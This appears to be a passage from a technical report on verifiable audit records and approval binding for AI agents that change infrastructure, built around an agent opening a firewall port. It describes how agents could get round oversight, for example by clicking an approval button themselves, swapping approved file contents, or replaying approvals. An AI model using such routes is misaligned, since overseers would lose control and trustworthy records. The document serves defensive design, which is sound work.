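| Normal completion | $D$ and $O$ | Rule 218 added |

When an "allow" decision record has no outcome record, a reader of the log can't tell whether the command ran. After a restart, the gateway should look for such records and inspect the firewall. If the rules still match the pre-state digest, the command probably never took effect, although someone could have added the rule and removed it again. If rule 218 is there, the gateway can write a late outcome record, marked as observed after a crash. The firewall's syslog line from 14:05:07 would help confirm it.

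The agent has received no answer and may well send the request again. If the gateway runs the repeat without checking, the firewall may add an identical rule 219. If an administrator deletes rule 218 months later to close the port, rule 219 will keep it open. Giving each request a number and resolving the old record before acting on a repeat usually prevents this. It is safest for the firewall itself to reject a request number it has already processed, but not every product can do that.

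Faramesh handles duplicates by marking an action digest as consumed. Fatmi sent a million copies of one request through 64 parallel workers and found no double execution. The test shows that the workers coordinate properly, but not what happens if the machine crashes partway through. A crash can leave an approved action that never runs if the system sets the mark before execution, or let the action run twice if it sets the mark afterwards. The preprint defines the mark both ways, as a final decision in one place and a completed execution in another. The action digest is also an awkward key for detecting duplicates, since a company may have good reason to open the same port again next week.

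Fatmi insists that every retry go through a fresh evaluation, because the policy or the state may have changed since the first attempt. Elapsed time can also change the result. A retry at 14:33 comes 31 minutes after Dana's approval, so version 12 of the policy requires a refusal. If the first attempt had succeeded, the log would contain an "allow" without an outcome, followed by a "deny", while the port was open. An auditor who read only the last entry would wrongly conclude that the port had not been opened.

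Refusals need decision records too, because a refused action leaves no trace on the firewall. *aiAuthZ* stores a reason with each refusal, such as a forbidden file path or a role without the necessary rights. Each refused call adds a row to the log but does not count towards the agent's rate limit, so an attacker or an agent stuck in a loop could fill the log's storage with refusals.

A full log is a serious problem if the gateway refuses to act whenever it cannot write to the log. Faramesh follows this rule, and in Fatmi's tests all 200 simulated timeouts and emergency stops ended in a denial or deferral. The whole operation therefore depends on the log. A log that is available 99.9 per cent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, during which no agent can change the firewall. An outage could prevent an agent from closing port 5432 while someone is stealing data through it.

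Keeping the log on several machines reduces the risk. A company can also list a few emergency actions, such as closing a port, that may proceed with only a local record, which the gateway later copies to the main log. That seems reasonable for actions that only reduce access, but each exception creates a period in which the record is easier to lose or alter. If opening a port were on the list, an attacker would have a reason to bring the log down.

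In normal operation the delay is small. Fatmi measured a median of 2.24 milliseconds for a complete decision, including 0.71 milliseconds to write the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues report that their full system adds about 48 microseconds per event, but plain JSON logging took 20 in the same test, so the increase over ordinary logging is about 27. *aiAuthZ* reports 6 to 30 microseconds for a policy evaluation and two encrypted database writes. Forcing a write to an ordinary disk usually takes longer than that on its own, so this figure probably excludes durable storage. Keeping the log on a separate machine would add a network round trip to any of these times, but even a few milliseconds hardly matter for a change that waited three minutes after its approval.

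### Keeping the content private

$D$ and $O$ consist mostly of digests, so an auditor also needs the originals: the rule, the policy text, the firewall's state, Dana's approval and the command. Without them, the auditor can establish that a record existed but not what it was about. The originals can contain network layouts, personal names and sometimes passwords, so it makes sense to encrypt them and store them apart from the records. The company can then share the records with an outsider without revealing the content.

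A digest can fail to hide the value it stands for. Nobody can reverse SHA-256, but anyone can hash guesses and compare the results. Someone who sees the digest 7c1e…a9 and suspects that it stands for a rule on port 5432 can try all of the about 8.6 billion possible IPv4 address blocks. A fast graphics card can compute ten billion digests a second, so this takes less than a second. Finding an approver from a staff list of 500 takes at most 500 guesses.

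The standard defence is a salt, a random value that the gateway adds before hashing:

$$a = H(\text{salt} \,\|\, \text{canon}(\text{action}))$$

Adding a fresh 32-byte salt to each record makes guessing infeasible for anyone who doesn't have the salt. The gateway keeps the salt inside the encrypted original, so an auditor who may read the original also gets the salt. But identical actions no longer have identical digests, so Faramesh's method of spotting duplicates would need a separate, private digest. Dana's approval must also refer to the salted digest. The gateway can arrange this by choosing the salt when the request arrives and sending it to the approval service with the rule.

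Encryption also lets the company decide how much an auditor sees. Bindschaedler and colleagues set themselves the task of opening three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest. Their recorder groups events into epochs, of 100 events in most of their tests, and derives the keys in two stages with a standard key-derivation function:

$$K_t = \mathrm{HKDF}(\text{master},\ t), \qquad k_{t,i} = \mathrm{HKDF}(K_t,\ i)$$

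Here $K_t$ is the key for epoch $t$, and $k_{t,i}$ encrypts only event $i$. The company hands over three event keys. The auditor decrypts the three events, hashes the contents and compares the results with the digests in the log, so the company can't pass off invented contents as the originals. She can't derive any other keys from these three. But if a court orders the company to hand over $K_t$, every event in that epoch becomes readable. The scheme therefore limits disclosure only while the company chooses which keys to hand over.

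### Erasing content without breaking the chain

Audit logs are supposed to last, but data-protection rules often require organisations to delete personal data. Storing content separately from the records helps with this conflict. If the company destroys the encryption key for Dana's approval, nobody can read the approval any more, even in backups, but its digest stays in the decision record. Since the hash chain covers only the records, a check of the chain still passes.

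The key hierarchy makes erasing a single record harder. Deleting $k_{t,i}$ doesn't erase the record if the company can derive the key again from $K_t$. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this and say that erasure means destroying or re-wrapping the epoch's key material. But under their formula, anyone with the master secret can also recompute $K_t$, so the company would have to destroy the master secret too, and with it the keys to every other epoch. A company that expects to erase single records would do better to give each one an independent random key, although it would then have to store and back up many more keys and remove deleted keys from the backups as well.

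*aiAuthZ* uses a simpler method, in which a redaction routine clears the columns holding a row's encrypted content after the retention period and marks the row as redacted. The routine never deletes the row, and it adds an entry about the redaction to the chain. The chain remains valid because the row's hash covers the verdict and a digest of the content, but not the encrypted content.

The paper calls this "crypto-erasure", but it doesn't describe destroying any keys. All the encrypted columns depend on one master key, which the gateway needs for everything else, so the company could still decrypt the content from an old database backup. The content digests also stay in the log, and the paper mentions no salt, so anyone with the log could test guesses about short or predictable messages. The claim that the content becomes "unrecoverable" is therefore too strong. It would be much closer to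 true if each record had its own key and salt, both deleted with the content.

An administrator could also misuse redaction to hide what Dana approved. If they cleared the content early, the chain would still pass its check, so an auditor should compare every empty row with the redaction entries and the retention period.

Whether any of this satisfies data-protection law is unsettled. *aiAuthZ* presents its scheme as reconciling erasure with an unbroken audit history. The hash chain does stay unbroken, but that doesn't answer the legal question. Bindschaedler and colleagues are more careful, saying that compliance with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether someone can link the remaining metadata to a person. In Dana's case, a record without readable content might still show that the network team's only member on duty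 approved something at 14:02. The GDPR also lets organisations keep data needed for legal claims, so the company might be entitled to refuse an erasure request while the dispute over the port is open. If the company destroys the key anyway, the auditor can still verify that an approval went into the decision, but not that it was Dana's.

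## How the system's state before and after the change is fixed

The pre-state digest in the decision record, 2f60…c4, is a hash of the firewall's rules just before Dana's change. There were 41 rules then and 42 afterwards. The new rule is number 218 because this firewall never reuses the number of a deleted rule. But a firewall holds much more than its rules, so the gateway's designer has to decide how much of it to hash.

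### How much of the firewall to hash

The narrowest option is to digest only the new rule. The pre-state digest then represents "no such rule" and the post-state digest represents the text of rule 218. Other people's changes almost never alter these digests, but the digests omit the other rules that affect what rule 218 does. Most firewalls apply the first rule that matches a connection. Suppose rule 31 comes before rule 218 and blocks the guest Wi-Fi, 10.20.200.0/24, from the database. Whether rule 218 lets guests in then depends on rule 31, which the digests don't cover.

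Hashing the whole rule set, in order, covers this, but any other rule change also alters the digest. If administrators make eight changes in a ten-hour day, about 4 per cent of three-minute windows and about a third of 30-minute windows contain at least one.

Hashing the whole host would also cover the firmware, user accounts and routing tables, so it could expose a manipulated operating system. But the host's log files grow with every connection, so two digests taken a second apart would differ. The digests alone wouldn't show whether a new log line or a backdoor caused the difference.

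For Dana's change, the rule set is the sensible middle scope for the hash, with two corrections. Many firewalls export each rule with a count of how often it has matched, and the encoder has to drop these counts. Rules can also refer to named address groups stored elsewhere. If rule 12 admits the group "db-admins", someone can add a member to the group without changing the rule, so the hashed state should include the groups that the rules mention.

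The state that needs recording depends on the action. For shutting down a server, *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) counts the network layout, current traffic, ownership, protection tags and any ongoing incident as relevant state. Traffic changes constantly, and comparing digests shows whether it has changed but not by how much. Where small changes are acceptable, the record therefore needs the actual values. A design published by O'Reilly for an agent that trades on financial markets sets a tolerance for each field. The software aborts a trade if the price has moved by more than 2 per cent or if the position held has changed at all.

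### Digests, counters and snapshots

Git, the version-control system in which most programmers keep their code, shows how to reduce many files to one digest:

1. Git hashes the contents of each file.
2. For each folder, it makes a list of the names and digests inside and hashes the list.
3. It hashes the digest of the top folder together with the author, the message and the digest of the previous version. The result is the commit ID.

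Changing one character in one file therefore changes the commit ID, but everything in unaffected folders keeps its digest. Git has traditionally used SHA-1, an older hash function, and researchers have produced two different files with the same SHA-1 digest. A record meant for use in disputes should use Git's newer SHA-256 format instead. A commit ID identifies only the files in Git. If the company keeps its firewall configuration there, the ID identifies the rules the firewall should have, but the rules actually running on it may differ.

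For settings read from a live system, the gateway can build a Merkle tree, a tree of digests whose root commits to everything below it. It sorts the settings by key, hashes each key with its value, and then hashes the results in pairs until one digest remains:

$$\ell_i = H(0 \,\|\, \text{canon}(k_i, v_i)), \qquad n = H(1 \,\|\, n_{\text{left}} \,\|\, n_{\text{right}})$$

The leading 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off an inner node as a setting. With 42 rules as the leaves, the company can prove that rule 218 was in the set by revealing that rule and at most six digests. The other 41 rules stay private, provided each leaf has a salt. For a firewall, each value must include the rule's position. If the tree contained only rule numbers and texts, someone could move rule 31 below rule 218 without changing the root.

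Terraform is a tool that changes infrastructure to match a written description. It compares the description with the existing systems and saves the necessary steps as a plan, which a person can review. It also keeps its own record of the infrastructure in a file whose serial number rises with each new version. If that number has changed since the plan was made, Terraform will not apply the plan. This stops two Terraform users from overwriting each other's changes, but the check misses edits made outside Terraform, such as a colleague's change in the firewall's own console, because they leave the number unchanged.

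Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, marks each stored object with a resourceVersion. The server assigns a new one every time the object is modified, even by a routine status report, and rejects an update that carries an old one.

Snapshots of a database or a storage volume preserve the data itself, which none of the other identifiers do. But a snapshot's ID is only a name the storage system assigns, so someone has to hash the contents to create a commitment to them. For a database, it is better to hash the rows in a fixed order than the raw disk blocks, because two databases with the same rows can have different blocks. Hashing requires reading all the data, which takes over eight minutes per terabyte at two gigabytes a second.

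| Identifier | What it stands for | Cryptographic commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| Git commit ID | All files and the history before them | Yes |
| Merkle root | All keys and values in the tree | Yes |
| Terraform serial number | A version of Terraform's own picture | No, a counter |
| Kubernetes resourceVersion | A stored version of one object | No, a version marker |
| Snapshot ID | A stored copy | No, until someone hashes the copy |

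Only the commitments let an outsider check the content without trusting the server that assigned the label. But a counter can reveal that a change was made and then reversed, which a digest misses. If a colleague deletes rule 31 at 14:03 and restores it at 14:04, the digest is the same as before, but the counter has risen by two. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Effect*, treat this as a question of authority, since a permission withdrawn and granted again is not the same as an uninterrupted one. When they removed from their system the counter that distinguishes the two, 6 of 120 test cases ended in an unauthorised write. A careful record would contain both a digest and a counter.

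As with the other digests, the company must also keep the original, in this case the full list of 41 rules. The record format in *One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026) was first described as if the digests alone allowed exact reconstruction, and its developers corrected this after a review.

### When the state moves after the check

Suppose Dana approves the agent's rule at 14:02, knowing that rule 31 keeps guests out. At 14:04 a colleague deletes rule 31 during a clean-up, and at 14:05 the agent's rule opens the database to the guest Wi-Fi. Each step was in order when someone checked it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines it for AI agents as a gap between reading a state and acting on it, during which something else can change that state.

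A conditional write closes the gap. The gateway sends the pre-state digest along with the command, and the firewall carries out the command $f$ only if its state $s$ still matches:

$$\text{if } H(\text{canon}(s)) = d_{\text{pre}}\text{: } s \leftarrow f(s), \quad \text{otherwise refuse}$$

The comparison and the change have to be a single step that nothing can interrupt. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured what happens otherwise by running sixteen kinds of infrastructure operation on a PostgreSQL database while a second program changed the data. When the second program made its change exactly between a separate check and the write, 45.5 per cent of all trials ended in an unsafe write, the same share as with no check at all. With random timing, the figure never exceeded 0.2 per cent. A separate check therefore works well when conflicting changes are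 timed by chance, but gives poor protection against an attacker who can choose the moment.

A strict condition also refuses many harmless changes. Zheng and colleagues tested each method on 1,600 of them. A condition on the entire state blocked all of them, and a condition on the version of the affected record blocked 80 per cent. A condition on named facts, such as "the snapshot has passed validation", blocked none. All three prevented every unsafe write that the listed facts covered. The researchers then tried five dangers that the list had left out, such as an expired approval. The condition on named facts let all five through, while the other two methods stopped three and missed the two that arose in a different table.

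The mixture of harmless and harmful changes was fixed in advance, so these percentages don't predict how often a real gateway would refuse a change. For a firewall with a handful of changes a day, I expect a condition on the whole rule set would cause few refusals. Such a condition also needs no list of facts that someone could forget to complete.

The gateway should store the version or digest it reads and insert it into the command, so that the check does not depend on the model copying it correctly. When Zheng and colleagues let the models copy the version number into their own requests, 4.9 per cent of decisions led to unsafe writes, because a wrong number sometimes happened to match the new state. One small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a number other than the one it had seen in 43.7 per cent of its requests. Models that copied the number accurately caused almost no unsafe writes.

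A condition on the firewall's state doesn't protect against changes to an approval held in another system. In the same experiments, 9.1 per cent of trials were unsafe when permission came from a separate service and someone could revoke it between the check and the write. One remedy is to make the approval depend on the state. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a design for coding agents in which an approval contains the digest of the code version it was given for, and any newer version voids the approval.

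Two agents that change the same firewall can also undo each other's work. *CoAgent* (2026) distinguishes writes that build on the existing state from "blind" writes that replace it. If two agents each read the 41 rules, add one and send back the complete list, the second list erases the first agent's rule. The firewall ends up with 42 rules instead of 43, even though both agents received a success message. With a conditional write, the firewall would refuse the second list.

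A refused agent will probably try again, and the wording of the refusal affects whether it repeats the same request. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, after a change had made the action unsafe, models repeated the request in 48.2 per cent of cases if they learned only that the version had changed and then read a possibly outdated copy. The rate fell to 1.6 per cent when the refusal named the failed condition and the current value.

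### Interfaces without conditions

Conditional writes are common in programming interfaces. HTTP supports them through the If-Match header, which *S-Bus* (2026) notes has offered this protection since 1999. But If-Match protects only one resource at a time, and the client must keep track of anything else it has read. If each firewall rule is a separate resource, a write conditional on rule 218 being unchanged can still succeed after rule 31 has changed.

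Ordinary web pages offer no way to make a change conditional on the state being unchanged. An agent that operates a firewall through its browser console looks at the page, spends several seconds or more choosing an action and then clicks, although the page may have changed in the meantime. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) identifies the lack of a combined check-and-act step as the root cause of this flaw and proposes a check immediately before each click, which shortens the gap without closing it. Agent-side measures have had modest success elsewhere too. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), *Mind the Gap* combined rewritten prompts, state monitoring and merged tool calls, and reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12 to 8 per cent on 66 tasks.

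Some firewalls let an administrator lock the configuration. The gateway can then take the lock, read and compare the rules, make the change, read the rules again and release the lock. If there is no lock, the company can give the gateway the only password and have it process one change at a time. Both methods work only if nobody can change the rules without going through the gateway. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), which uses an agent's firewall rule as its example, gives a broker the gateway's role and has it abort if the firewall's state has changed since the approval.

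### What a matching post-state shows

After the command, the gateway reads the rules again and gets the post-state digest 6ec5…08. It can also calculate the expected digest beforehand by adding the approved rule to its copy of the 41 rules. If the two digests match, the firewall had exactly the expected 42 rules when the gateway read them.

The match doesn't prove that the gateway's command added rule 218, because the digests show only the net difference between the two readings. A colleague could have typed the same rule by hand a second earlier, and the firewall could have ignored the command as a duplicate. A conditional write would rule this out. The colleague could also have opened a different port and closed it again between the readings, which the digests wouldn't show.

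Hashes also do not cover effects outside the hashed state. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that marks an invoice as paid. A trigger, which is code that the database runs automatically after certain changes, then adds a notification that nobody approved. Checking the invoice alone would not reveal the notification.

The EffectMatch system has the approving party list the permitted changes in advance. It runs the command inside a database transaction, which it can still cancel, and collects every change to the tables that the command could reach, including changes made by triggers. It commits the transaction only if the two lists are identical. If it can't establish that it has collected every change, it labels the result "indeterminate".

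Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on three database tasks by introducing hidden extra writes, missing rows and altered values. EffectMatch stopped all 27 faulty runs and completed every clean one, while a checker that examined only the submitted commands let all 27 faulty runs through. The faults were artificial, however, and someone had to specify the correct result for each task beforehand. Specifying the result is laborious for most business tasks but easy for a firewall rule. Many firewalls also have an equivalent of the open transaction, a candidate configuration that takes effect only when someone commits it. The gateway could hash the candidate, compare it with the expected result and commit it if they match.

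### Partial failure and rollback

Companies often run firewalls in pairs, so that one can take over if the other fails. If the first accepts rule 218 and the second times out, the outcome record needs a separate post-state digest for each machine. Many devices also keep the running configuration separate from the one they load after a restart. If the gateway hashes only the running rules, the auditor can't tell whether rule 218 would survive a restart.

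A record can also describe a change that never took effect. *Beyond Memory* (2026) points out that a system may sign a receipt for a storage transaction that is later cancelled. The post-state should therefore come from a fresh reading taken after the change is permanent.

A retry after a partial failure needs an identifier that does not depend on the system's state. The design published by O'Reilly derives it from the task, the step and the parameters, and leaves out the digest of the surroundings. Otherwise, the half-finished change would alter the digest, and the system would treat the retry as a new action.

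If the company removes rule 218 at 14:12, the firewall has the same 41 rules as before and the digest is 2f60…c4 again. But the port was open for seven minutes. Many firewalls let existing connections continue after the rule that allowed them is removed, so someone could still be copying the database. A rollback is also a change, and it needs its own decision and outcome records so that the return to the old digest doesn't hide the period when the port was open.

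Agbedo and Qu (2026), in *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement*, tested a procedure that checks the post-state before declaring a change complete and rolls back if necessary. It moves a security policy between three stages, Monitor, Alert and Enforce. They ran 36 scripted scenarios twice on simulated versions of two commercial firewall managers, once with this procedure and once with a scripted operator. Both runs of a pair had the same starting state, the same AI recommendation and the same scheduled faults. Both also used a record with seven fields:

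- timestamp
- actor
- policy identifier
- pre-state
- post-state
- pointer to the supporting evidence
- outcome

The score, which Agbedo and Qu call Control, runs from 0 to 1. It is the average of four measures: whether the record shows the movement between states, whether it names an actor and evidence, how complete its fields are, and whether any necessary rollback finished within 60 seconds. The procedure averaged 0.972 and the scripted operator 0.720. The procedure scored higher in 26 pairs, the same in nine and lower in one. The largest difference was on the first measure, where the procedure averaged 0.972 and the operator 0.472.

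In the pair where the procedure did worse, it correctly refused an unauthenticated attempt to reach the Enforce stage but kept no record of the refusal. In another scenario, with a deliberately slow connection, the procedure needed 121 seconds to restore the old state, twice the permitted time, because no rollback can make the simulated firewall respond faster. Only four scenarios produced rollback times. The procedure met the time limit in three of them, and the operator met it in one.

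The overall gap is hard to interpret because the two sides had different scoring rules, as Agbedo and Qu acknowledge. For example, they scored completeness on the procedure's last record but averaged it over all the operator's entries. They later applied the operator's looser rule for recorded states to the procedure and got the same results, but they did not align the other rules. They used no real operators or firewalls. The recorded states also appear to be the names of the three stages, which are far coarser than a digest of 42 rules.

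### Effects that leave no state

Some actions have effects that the gateway can't read back. If the agent emails the new database address to a supplier, the company's systems won't show what the supplier now knows, and a rollback won't change it. The gateway could read the copy in the "sent" folder, but someone can delete that copy, and it doesn't show that the message left the company's systems.

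The outcome record can contain a digest of the exact message and the mail server's reply. A signed reply would be better evidence. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving a request sign a receipt containing the result, the time, and digests of the input and output. For the email, such a receipt would show that the mail server accepted the message, but not that the supplier received or read it. If no receipt arrives, the outcome should be recorded as unknown.

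### Checking by running it again

Besides comparing digests, an auditor who has the 41 stored rules can load them onto a spare firewall with the same firmware, send the recorded command and hash the result. If the hash is 6ec5…08, the command was sufficient to produce the recorded state. Otherwise, something else contributed or a record is wrong.

This works because the firewall's configuration software is deterministic, meaning that the same state and input always give the same result:

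$$(s_{k+1},\ y_k) = M(s_k,\ x_k)$$

Here $M$ is the machine, $x_k$ its $k$-th input and $y_k$ its output. Anyone with the starting state $s_0$ and all the inputs can recompute every later state. If the firewall assigns each rule a random identifier, that identifier is also an input, and the auditor has to take it from the log.

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) applied this idea to networks of computers whose owners may not trust one another. Each computer keeps a secure record of the messages it sends and receives. To check a computer, another one feeds the recorded incoming messages to its own copy of the software and compares the messages this copy sends with those in the record. A difference is evidence of a fault that the owner can't deny, and the owner of a computer that has behaved correctly can refute false accusations. The guarantee covers only faults whose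 effects reach a correctly working computer. *PeerReview* was practical enough for a network file system, a peer-to-peer system and a system for distributing data to many recipients.

*Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) extended replay to whole programs that were not designed for auditing. The program runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, which records everything that could vary between runs, such as network packets and the exact timing of events. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob play the shooting game Counterstrike. Only Bob's computer keeps track of his ammunition, so Alice can't see whether he has given himself an endless supply. She can replay his recorded inputs on an unmodified copy of the game, and if he has cheated, that copy will run out of ammunition where his did not.

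An AI model doesn't fit this scheme easily. Models usually pick each word partly at random, and small differences in how the hardware adds numbers can change the choice even when the random seed is fixed. Zheng and colleagues measured this by repeating their runs on other machines with identical model files, scenarios and seeds. Llama-3.2-3B chose the same action every time but gave the same version number in only 57 per cent of cases. A provider may also have withdrawn the model by the time of the audit.

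The log should therefore treat the model's output as an input $x_k$, like a keystroke in Bob's game. The auditor takes the recorded tool call as given and replays what the harness, the gateway and the firewall did with it. The replay can't show that the model would make the same request again, but she doesn't need to know that to establish who authorised the change. She does need the original requests, and *Beyond Memory* warns that deleting old ones can leave a system able to reject duplicates but unable to reproduce its decisions.

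To find out why the agent made the request, she would also need to know what the model had in front of it, which may have differed from the firewall's real state. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose that the harness write a record whenever information moves between the outside world, the model's working text, the session history and long-term memory. They identify eight such transfers:

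- reading something from outside
- assembling the text for the model
- shortening older text
- writing to memory
- merging memories
- acting
- rolling back
- delegating to another agent

Each record contains digests of the step's input and output, the source and its trust level, any approval, and the digest of the previous record. If the harness had shortened the agent's notes and dropped the sentence "guests must never reach the database", the record of that step would show the loss. For a rollback, the record links the restored files to the state of the model's server, because the server may keep working data from cancelled steps. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, such leftover data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases.

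Shah and Kathrotia tested the proposal on 240 runs, half of them with one of six kinds of injected fault. Checks on the full records detected 98.3 per cent of the faulty runs, without false alarms, while checks on a log of tool calls alone detected 16.7 per cent. Most of the checks are simple comparisons with median times of 12 to 82 microseconds. The detection rate is likely to be lower in ordinary use, because Shah and Kathrotia chose the kinds of fault their records are meant to capture. They also assume that the harness is trustworthy. If an intruder controls it, the auditor can rely only on the command and the firewall states that the gateway itself recorded.

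## How an approval is tied to a person and to the exact change

The digest d8a3…5e in the decision record stands for the original of Dana's approval. Suppose that original is a line from the harness's log, "approved by: dana". The hash chain can show that nobody has edited the line since, but the line doesn't establish:

- which Dana it means, or whether she had signed in
- whether she, the harness or the agent caused the entry
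- which rule she saw, and for which firewall
- whether she was in the network team that afternoon
- whether the same approval had already served for another change

### Confirmations and grants

Many agents pause before a risky tool call and show a box with an "Approve" button. The harness displays the box and reports the click, so it could report a click that never happened. An agent that operates Dana's browser could also press the button itself. Such a click is a confirmation rather than a grant. A grant comes from an authorisation server, a separate service that signs people in, checks what they may permit and issues a permission that the gateway can verify.

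*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to OAuth 2.0, the framework behind most "allow this app to use your account" dialogs. The draft states that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The agent has to turn the confirmation into an authorisation at the server before it accesses a protected resource. By September 2026 an IETF working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, AIMS. Section 10.7 of AIMS keeps the sentence, as quoted in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026). AIMS is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

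For the firewall rule, the agent would request permission from the authorisation server, which would send a notification to Dana's phone. She approves the request there, so her credentials never pass through the agent, and the server issues a signed token. In one common format, the token names Dana as the person and the agent as the program acting for her. Kasselman and colleagues recommend an existing protocol, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, for the notification, but admit that it doesn't fit well when confirmation is needed mid-task.

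A grant can still be too broad. If Dana's token permits "firewall changes" for an hour, the agent can open any port with it. *Rich Authorization Requests*, an OAuth extension, lets the token carry structured details instead, such as the port and the address range. A valid token can also be issued without a person's involvement, because OAuth lets an agent obtain one using only its own credentials. An auditor who checks only the server's signature would accept that token too.

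### What the approval has to contain

A sound approval $g$ for the example has these fields, and Dana signs them all together:

$$g = \big(\text{approver},\ \text{role},\ \text{firewall},\ a,\ H(\text{pre-state}),\ H(\text{policy}),\ t_{\text{exp}},\ n\big), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_{\text{Dana}},\ \text{canon}(g))$$

Here $a$ is the action digest, $t_{\text{exp}}$ the expiry time (14:32, under the 30-minute rule) and $n$ a single-use number. Each field blocks a different substitution:

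| Field | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Approver and role | A colleague who left the network team last month approves the rule |
| Firewall | The agent opens the same port on another machine |
| Action digest | The agent opens port 22, or admits 10.20.0.0/15 |
| Pre-state digest | The change runs after someone has deleted rule 31, which kept guests out |
| Policy digest | An approval given under version 12 still counts after version 13 takes effect |
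| Expiry time | The agent uses the approval at 17:00 |
| Single-use number | The agent opens the port again after an administrator has closed it |
| Signature | The agent writes the approval itself |

The approval needs a separate field to identify the firewall because the canonical rule contains only a port, a protocol, an address range and the word "permit". The pre-state digest would not always show that a change had been redirected to another firewall, since the two firewalls of a pair normally hold the same rules. The digest also doesn't prevent someone from replaying an approval. Once an administrator has removed rule 218 at 14:12, the firewall's digest returns to its earlier value, so if someone reused the approval at 14:20, every field except the single-use number would still match.

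If the approval service draws $n$ at random when the request arrives, $n$ also gives the earliest time that the 30-minute rule needs, provided the service truthfully reports when it drew $n$.

Dana's signature alone can't prove her role, so the authorisation server looks up her team when she approves and adds its own signature to hers. The evidence then remains valid if she later changes teams. The auditor must also know that the public key is Dana's, because an administrator who can register a second key under her name can approve changes as Dana with signatures that verify. The record of when and how she registered her key should therefore be kept with the evidence, preferably where this administrator can't edit it.

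### Using an approval only once

The gateway has to compare the approval with what it is about to run. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system whose gateway at first checked only the digest of the agent's stated intention. An agent could get a file approved, swap its contents and have the new contents executed. Jing then bound the approval to the exact bytes of the file. A later version blocked only 77.8 per cent of replays in tests, and the figure rose to 100 per cent once each approval became single-use.

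The single-use number works only if the gateway records which numbers it has already accepted. The gateway must check the number, mark it as used and release the change in a single step, as with a conditional write. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026), a specification from a security company, therefore gives each grant a state. It starts as "issued" and ends as "consumed", "expired" or "revoked", all of which are permanent.

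Wu and colleagues also treat the decision, the grant and the use of the grant as separate steps. A favourable decision about Dana's rule supports a grant for that rule alone, but nothing can run until the agent presents the grant and the gateway checks the current conditions again. Two policies govern the decision. In the firewall case, a root policy might forbid opening a database to the whole internet, while an operational policy sets the 30-minute rule. The operational policy can require more evidence but can't remove any of the root policy's requirements. If the system can't reach the approval service, the approval's status is "unknown", and only "valid" counts in favour of the change.

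The company tested a small version for bank transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant led to exactly one transfer. The grants were stored in the memory of a single program, so the tests don't cover a crash or several gateways that share a database. Wu and colleagues do not claim that the system is ready for production.

A related internet draft adds evidence about the machine that made the request. In remote attestation, hardware signs a report about the software running on a computer. Das (2026), in *Attestation-Bound Execution Finality for AI Accelerators and Confidential Workloads*, objects that a machine running exactly the right software can still produce a harmful command. The draft therefore proposes a signed "execution handle" that contains:

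- the digest of the exact operation
- the identity of the requesting program
- a reference to the attestation result
- the gateway for which the handle is meant
- the times of issue and expiry
- a random single-use number and a transaction number

The gateway rebuilds the operation from the request it receives instead of relying on a digest that the agent supplies. It also checks the signature, the times and both numbers before anything runs. Das lists ten test cases, including one that raises a payment from $100 to $100,000 after approval, but reports no finished implementation or measurements. The handle could show that the company's approved harness requested the rule, but it has no field for a human approver or for the state of the target, so the gateway would also need Dana's approval.

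### Signing what is on the screen

WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, gives Dana a practical way to sign. Her private key is stored in her phone or a small hardware token, which uses it only after she touches the device and, if the service requires it, enters a PIN or gives a fingerprint. When she signs in to a website, the site sends a random challenge and the device signs it. This proves that someone with her device signed in, but not what they clicked afterwards. If she signs in at 09:00 and presses "Approve" at 14:02, the only evidence of the click is the server's own log.

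For an approval, the service can put the change into the challenge:

$$c = H(\text{canon}(g)), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}\big(sk_{\text{Dana}},\ \text{device data} \,\|\, H(\text{browser data})\big)$$

1. The approval service fills in the fields of $g$ and computes the challenge $c$.
2. Dana's browser adds the address of the website to the challenge. A phishing site can therefore obtain only signatures that name the wrong address.
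3. Her device adds a note of whether it checked a PIN or fingerprint, and signs.
4. The gateway rebuilds $g$ from the change it is about to make, recomputes $c$ and verifies the signature.

If the agent has changed /16 to /15 in the meantime, the challenge no longer matches. The agent can't produce a new signature without getting Dana to touch her device again. Many passkeys sync between a person's devices through a cloud account, so a key that never leaves one device is safer for approvals this important.

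Since 2019, European payment law has required a similar link between an approval and a specific online payment. Under Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, banks must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Any change to either invalidates the code. Banks must also protect the information on the payer's screen, because otherwise the screen could show 50 euros while the code authorised a payment of 5,000.

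WebAuthn does not solve that problem, because the device's prompt names the website but not the firewall rule, which appears only on the approval page. The first edition of the standard had an optional extension for showing transaction text on the device, but browsers did not adopt it and the second edition dropped it. A compromised approval page could therefore show Dana 10.20.5.0/24 while her device signs a challenge for 10.20.0.0/16.

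Adding a digest of the displayed text to $g$ helps an auditor detect honest mistakes. If the page described the change as "reporting access for the finance team" and left out the address range, the auditor can see that Dana was not shown the range. But a compromised page can display one text and record another. An app on Dana's phone that receives the canonical rule and composes its own description is a stronger defence, since an attacker would have to control both devices or the service that supplies them.

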